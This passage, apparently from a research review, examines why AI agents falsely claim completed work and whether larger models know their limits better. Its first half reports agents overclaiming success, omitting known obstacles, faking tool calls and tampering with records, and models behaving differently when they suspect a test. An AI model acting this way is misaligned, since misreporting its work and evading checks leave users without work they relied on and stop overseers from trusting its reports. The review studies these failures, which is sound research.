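False statements about which actions the agent had taken, the kind that OverclaimBench measures, made up only 3.8%. The true share is probably higher, because a user soon notices that a server still crashes but may never find out that an agent left a file unread.

Resolving a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

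### What developers and METR report

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), a report on testing and safety, has a section on "blocker deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's summary that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". If OpenAI is right that the obstacles were known, the models did not omit them out of ignorance.

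Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, also date from November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that they voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that reports more carefully when it suspects a test will look more honest in its system card than it is in real use. Smyth and colleagues tried to limit this effect by using natural-sounding tasks, and note that if agents overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the true rates of overclaiming are higher than those they measured.

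Anthropic reported that the earlier Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. This is a different failing from overclaiming, since nobody in OverclaimBench told the models to lie. Mowshowitz, however, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, read that model's card as showing a considerable improvement in honesty, especially in agentic work.

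Developers have known about the problem for some time. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours seen in coding. Both families still overclaimed often in OverclaimBench.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in May 2026 that models overclaim and that they cheat more on its hardest tasks. It also documented agents that made up accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. In August it reported on its investigation of the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to Smyth and colleagues' account of the findings, agents that expected the scorer to inspect their records tried out ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained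 clear evidence of faked tool calls. Checking an agent's report against its records is therefore reliable only if the agent could not alter them.

### Does the agent not know?

The simplest explanation for a false report is that the agent believes it, and this fits many of the claims that work is correct. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failures on terminal tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 by the agent program openJiuwen, running the model Kimi K3. Of these, 35 ended with a final report, and every report said that the agent had verified all the requirements. The agent had seen a discrepancy in only three of these cases, and it blamed the discrepancy on something outside its work. In the other 32, it had checked its work against the wrong standard. In one task, for example, it brought its count of mismatches down to zero by comparing frame 60 of its own model of a console with frame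 40 of the output it was testing.

An agent can also be wrong about what it has just read. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off on the proof. In the runs where the model signed off, it restated the faulty step correctly without noting the change, and said it had checked the argument line by line. The team suggests that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of reading the text. If so, its claim to have checked was false, but the model may not have detected any problem.

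In other cases, the agent already had evidence that it had failed. *RUIBench* showed a fresh judge only the final camera images that the agents had already received. The judge recognised failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 80.9% of Codex's, though a judge inclined to see failure everywhere would also do well on this measure. The agents had made most of these claims without looking again. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) sorts 21 false completion reports by what the agent had read beforehand. In six, the agent had inspected the target and found nothing there, but still reported that the job was done.

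An agent can have evidence and fail to use it, so the agents in these cases may not have known that their reports were false. The false claims in OverclaimBench are harder to explain by ignorance, for three reasons.

The agent can check whether it opened a file without judging the quality of anything, because its own tool calls are part of the text it works from when it writes the report.

Forgetting is also unlikely in the smaller tasks. All the files in the security audit total about 17,000 tokens, 3.5% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models. Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files, claimed to have read the full source, and missed all four defects.

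Agents that had read less than a tenth of the folder claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If the false claims came from losing track, they should have become rarer as the number of unread files grew, because someone who loses count might overlook three files out of 240 but would hardly overlook 200.

### Did training reward the appearance of success?

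The other explanation is that post-training rewarded agents for seeming to succeed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in April 2026 that current agents oversell incomplete work because they optimise for apparent success. In 2025, OpenAI had similarly attributed its model o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Both accounts are taken from Smyth and colleagues' summary. OpenAI's is stronger evidence because the company could inspect the training, but it concerns only one model.

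The incentive is easy to work out. Suppose an agent has done part of a job. An honest report earns a reward of $r$. A claim of completion earns 1 if the grader believes it and costs $k$ if the grader finds it false, which happens with probability $d$. Claiming completion pays on average when

$$(1-d)-dk>r,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad d<\frac{1-r}{1+k}.$$

If an honest partial report scores 0.4 and a discovered false claim scores nothing ($k=0$), the grader has to catch more than 60% of false claims before honest reporting scores higher on average. With a penalty of 1, the threshold falls to 30%. A grader that reads only the final report will catch very few. The incentive is the same as in tests that reward guessing, except that the agent gains by misdescribing its work rather than by offering an answer that might be right.

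Advani found that language models acting as judges took a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete. On AppWorld, which has no closing messages, long sequences of actions misled them instead, and their AUROC for detecting false success was at best 0.54. Access to the record helps, but graders can still miss many false claims. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report and the full record and asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them. With a checklist based on the kinds of false claim the researchers had identified, it found 87.0% and raised fewer false alarms.

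Some evidence suggests that models learn to exploit such weaknesses during training. Yang and colleagues describe a model that was trained to predict what an agent's tools would return and learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from the judge went up, but its accuracy did not. Smyth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who showed that training on human feedback can make a model better at convincing people without making it correspondingly more correct.

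Training could have produced false reports in two ways. Graders may have seen false reports and rewarded them. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always finished them, so a model that learned to report completion earned the same rewards as one that learned to complete the work and then report it. The two models would behave differently only when the work became tedious, as when an agent has to read 519 documents, because claiming to have read them takes no effort.

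Advani's results fit poorly with the second version, since false success was more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration. METR, by contrast, found the most cheating on its hardest tasks. The studies may disagree because they counted different behaviours, but it remains unclear whether difficulty causes false claims.

It is also unclear how well training can fix this problem. OpenAI reported reducing o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet 93.6% of the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The effect of the training may not have generalized from impossible tasks to ones that are possible but long, or later training may have undone it.

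Neither version requires the agent to intend to deceive anyone. A model could write "I read all 240 files" because that sentence usually follows a request for a full review, without representing that a reader will believe it. Training of this kind could even leave an agent ignorant of what it has done, because an agent that earns the same reward whether or not it checks its record has no reason to check. If an agent's claim contradicts its own context, that is good evidence that it lacked a reason to be accurate, but weaker evidence about what it believed or intended.

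### An experiment that would separate them

A researcher could stop an agent just before it writes its report and continue from that point in several copies, each with a different final instruction. All the copies would have the same history, so any difference between their reports would come from that instruction.

| What a copy receives | If the agent doesn't know | If training rewarded apparent success |
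|---|---|---|
| A plain question about which files it never opened | Makes the same mistake as in the report | Answers correctly |
| An accurate list of the unopened files, then the request for a report | Admits the gap | Often still claims a complete review or leaves the gap out |
| Notice that a program will compare the report with the record | Changes little | Makes fewer false claims |

The second row provides the strongest evidence, because an agent that has just received the list and still claims a complete review can't usefully be called ignorant. The plain question is weaker evidence, because a correct answer shows only that the agent could have found the information if it had looked. The notice is weaker still, since it might prompt the agent to check its record, which would also remove honest mistakes. Another copy should receive an equally long list on a different subject, to check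 whether any reminder makes agents more careful.

These comparisons could show that an agent had the information and misreported it, but not that its training was responsible. To test that, a developer would have to train two copies of one model on the same long tasks. The first copy's grader would see only the final report, while the second copy's would check the report against the record and deduct points for false claims. If the first copy overclaimed much more on new tasks, even when given the list of unopened files, the grading would be the cause. If both overclaimed equally, the habit would have to come from something else, such as the examples of finished work that models learn to imitate.

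## Do larger and newer models know their limits better?

Newer models usually get more answers right, and this alone can make them look better calibrated. Suppose an older model gets 50% of a set of questions right, a newer one gets 85% right, and both state 90% confidence in every answer. The gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 40 percentage points to 5, even though both models state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong.

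| | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 40 points | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| Newer model, same questions | 85% | 5 points | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Newer model, harder questions | 50% | 40 points | 0.41 | 0.5 |

On the original questions, the newer model is far less overconfident and has a much better Brier score. But neither model's confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. On questions the newer model answers correctly only half the time, the full gap between its confidence and its accuracy returns.

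*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) reports a similar result for eleven post-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets. The table shows two of the three model families.

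| | ARC: accuracy | ARC: ECE | ARC: AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.527 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
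| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its accuracy and ECE add up to its average confidence. On ARC-Challenge, this sum is nearly the same for the three Gemma models, at 94%, 95% and 96%. The largest was right more than three times as often as the smallest, yet its confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes. Its ECE was nearly four times higher on the harder TruthfulQA questions than on ARC-Challenge.

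Shen concludes that calibration improves with size because accuracy rises towards a fixed level of confidence. That explains most of the fall in ECE, but not the rise in the Qwen models' AUROC from about chance to 0.655 and 0.629. The Llama models' AUROC stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 at every size.

A larger model can also look well calibrated on one set of questions and need a large correction on another. The temperature that best corrected Qwen2.5 7B's confidence was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, which turns a stated 90% into 91%, but 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which turns it into 56%.

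Shen then looked for confidence thresholds above which a model's error rate would be at most 20%, with 95% statistical certainty. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set had such a threshold. Two were Qwen2.5 7B and 14B on ARC-Challenge, where the models made so few errors that they would have met the limit even by answering every question. The third was the 14B model on TruthfulQA, where it got 21.5% of all questions wrong. Answering only above the threshold cut its error rate to 14.2%, but the model then answered only 43.6% of the questions.

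### Probabilities inside larger models

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger base models gave better calibrated probabilities to multiple-choice options. Nakkiran and colleagues cite two later papers that found improvement with scale on such questions. But in their own tests, which grouped sampled answers by meaning, they found no relation between a base model's accuracy and its calibration error when it answered directly. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish how much data and computing power went into their models.

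Their theory gives no reason to expect a relation, since it requires a model to predict the spread of its own answers, which a weak model can also do. Multiple-choice questions may differ because a model also has to match each option to its letter. A small model that does this badly could have poorly calibrated letter probabilities even if its sampled answers are well calibrated. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

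Post-trained models are often overconfident, but the more accurate a model is, the less overconfident it can be. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error among the overconfident models.

### Uncertainty over a long text

Most of what a model writes has no single right answer to check. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, therefore compared a model's uncertainty about the text it writes with how badly it predicts text that people wrote. The first quantity is its entropy and the second its log loss. If $\hat p$ is the model and $p^*$ the distribution of human text, the model is entropy-calibrated when

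$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat p}\,[\log\hat p(y)]\;=\;-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}\,[\log\hat p(y)].$$

Text becomes incoherent when its entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low. Base models tend to produce text with too much entropy, and the excess grows as they write because each odd word becomes part of the context and makes another odd word more likely.

To see whether scale should fix this, Cao and colleagues analysed a simple model that goes off course whenever it produces an item it saw only once in training. (Kalai and colleagues used the same kind of count to estimate how many birthdays a base model will get wrong.) If the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing a once-seen item after $m$ training examples is proportional to

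$$m^{\,1/\alpha-1}.$$

In human text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0. More data makes some rare items familiar, but it also brings in new ones that appear only once. For a collection of short stories with an $\alpha$ of 1.114, the exponent is about −0.10. To cut the error to a tenth, the data would have to grow by a factor $k$ for which

$$k^{-0.10}=\tfrac1{10},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=10^{10}.$$

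That is ten billion times as much data. Computer code has fewer rare items, with an $\alpha$ of 1.5 and a predicted exponent of −0.33, so a thousandfold increase would be enough.

The team then measured base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the exponent relating error to model size was about −0.13 for Wikipedia articles and stories and −0.35 for code, assuming that developers increase data in proportion to model size. At those rates, the largest Qwen2.5 model, which has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, would have about half the error on ordinary text and less than a fifth of the error on code. In the older Llama 2 and Pythia families, size made almost no difference on ordinary text.

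Post-training lowers entropy but makes models worse at predicting human text. In the largest models, it lowered entropy so far that they went from too uncertain to too certain. Even perfect entropy calibration would not show that a model knows which of its statements are false, because calibration is defined by comparing averages over whole texts, regardless of whether the statements in them are true.

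### Coding ability and discrimination

Barkan and colleagues ordered the models in each family by their average score on four capability tests to look for a trend in discrimination. Among Claude models, overconfidence about single-step Python tasks fell with each step up in capability, and AUROC tended to rise. GPT and Llama models showed no trend in either measure. Most of the Claude models still had lower AUROCs than several GPT and Llama models.

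The fall in overconfidence is weaker evidence than the rise in AUROC. One of the four capability tests was BigCodeBench, which also supplied the tasks, so higher-ranked models tended to succeed at more of them. Their overconfidence would have been lower even if they had stated the same confidence as lower-ranked models.

AUROC can also mislead when models improve, because it depends on which mistakes are left. Suppose a model has low confidence about obscure facts but confidently repeats a few common misconceptions. A successor that learns the obscure facts and keeps the misconceptions makes fewer mistakes, but its AUROC may fall because the remaining mistakes are the confident ones. A flat AUROC, as in the GPT and Llama families, therefore doesn't prove that the models learned nothing about their limits.

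### Declining more often

More capable models have not reliably had lower hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. Jackson and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had about half the rate of the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus. Llama 3.1 405B scored higher overall than larger and newer Kimi K2 models because it gave fewer wrong answers when it didn't know.

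The latest results from Artificial Analysis are also mixed. Claude models have the highest accuracy, but two Gemini 4 models and Command A+ have the lowest hallucination rates. The company plots the benchmark's net score against its general Intelligence Index, but the two are related partly because the index includes the benchmark.

Gemini 4 Carbon gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 on the original index and was 14 percentage points more accurate than Grok 4. Grok 4's accuracy was 39%, which implies that Gemini 3 Pro got about 53% of the questions right and 40% wrong, a hallucination rate of about 85%. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. The newer version of the test has different questions, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop in wrong answers, because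 the questions it omits are ones that had become too easy.

Gemini 4 Carbon must be fairly good at choosing which questions to decline. Over 90% of the answers it gave were right. If it had declined questions at random, it could have got over 90% of the whole test right by answering everything, which is implausible because the most accurate model gets 68%.

This doesn't show that the newer model is better than Gemini 3 Pro at recognising what it knows. Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer so rarely that its choices reveal little about how well it could recognise likely mistakes. Google may have improved this ability in the newer model, or it may have taught the newer model to act on an ability that Gemini 3 Pro already had.

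### From 2025 to 2026 on the same exam

Humanity's Last Exam offers a longer record of stated confidence. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity’s Last Exam*, reported low accuracy and poor calibration for the leading models of the time. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which tracks results on its 2,500 questions, puts the early calibration errors above 80% and the accuracies below 10%. It uses a root-mean-square version of calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does:

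$$\text{error}=\sqrt{\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

This error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. A model's average confidence is therefore at most its accuracy plus this error, and the last column of the table shows that sum. The other figures are Scale's, as reproduced with model names in the February 2026 and May versions of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

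| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |

Accuracy rises about tenfold from the first row to the last, but the final column shows no downward trend. So most or all of the fall in calibration error could come from the models answering more questions correctly while stating about the same confidence.

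Some models on the leaderboard did better than that. In late November 2026, the model in second place had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20%, so its average confidence was at most about 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right just as often but had an error of 51%, while a model with an accuracy of 20.3% had an error of 34%. Greater accuracy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a lower calibration error on this exam. The leaderboard gives no AUROCs, so the models with lower errors may state lower confidence on all their answers without being better at recognising the wrong ones.

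The way Scale Labs and its partners chose the questions also exaggerates the improvement. They considered a question only if several leading models of the time had failed it or, for multiple choice, had done no better than chance. This filter kept questions on which those models were confidently wrong and discarded many they would have answered correctly. Later models are tested on the same questions, which were not filtered by whether those later models failed them.

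Errors in the answer key have the opposite effect. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer when the key is wrong counts as overconfident, and better models will give such answers more often.

### Separating size, date and post-training

Most of these comparisons are between models that differ in several ways. GPT-5.4 Pro is newer than GPT-5 Pro, but OpenAI may also have changed its size, training data and post-training. Any of these changes could explain GPT-5.4 Pro's lower calibration error.

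Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' MMLU results come closer to separating the effect of size from that of post-training, because they cover a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. Among the base models, the larger Llama and Qwen models had only slightly lower ECEs than the smaller ones, and the larger Gemma model had a higher ECE. Among the post-trained models in chat format, the larger model's ECE was 35% to 43% lower in every family. Larger models may therefore lose less calibration in post-training, although their greater accuracy could account for part of the difference.

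The effect of release date is harder to isolate. Cao and colleagues suspect that entropy calibration improves faster with size in newer families because developers changed the training data, especially by adding a late training stage with better but less varied text. They couldn't check this because the training details of three of the four families are not public. Newer models may also have seen older test questions during training, which would raise their accuracy and shrink the gap between confidence and accuracy.

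A developer could separate these influences by training models of several sizes on the same data and saving each one before and after post-training. Changing only the data or the post-training method would show the effect of a newer version of either. The developer should also test each model on questions it gets right about half the time. A model that always gives its confidence as 90% would be overconfident by 40 points at any size, so greater knowledge alone would not make it look better calibrated.

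Basic measurements are missing for the newest models. Scale Labs lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but no calibration error. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and the Gemini 4 models have results on AA-Omniscience, but these depend on both how much a model knows and how readily it declines to answer. These models, along with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, appear to have no published AUROC for their stated confidence and no published test of whether they can predict their success on agent tasks. The more recent models with published forecasts of their own success include GLM-5.2, on terminal tasks, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on open mathematical conjectures.
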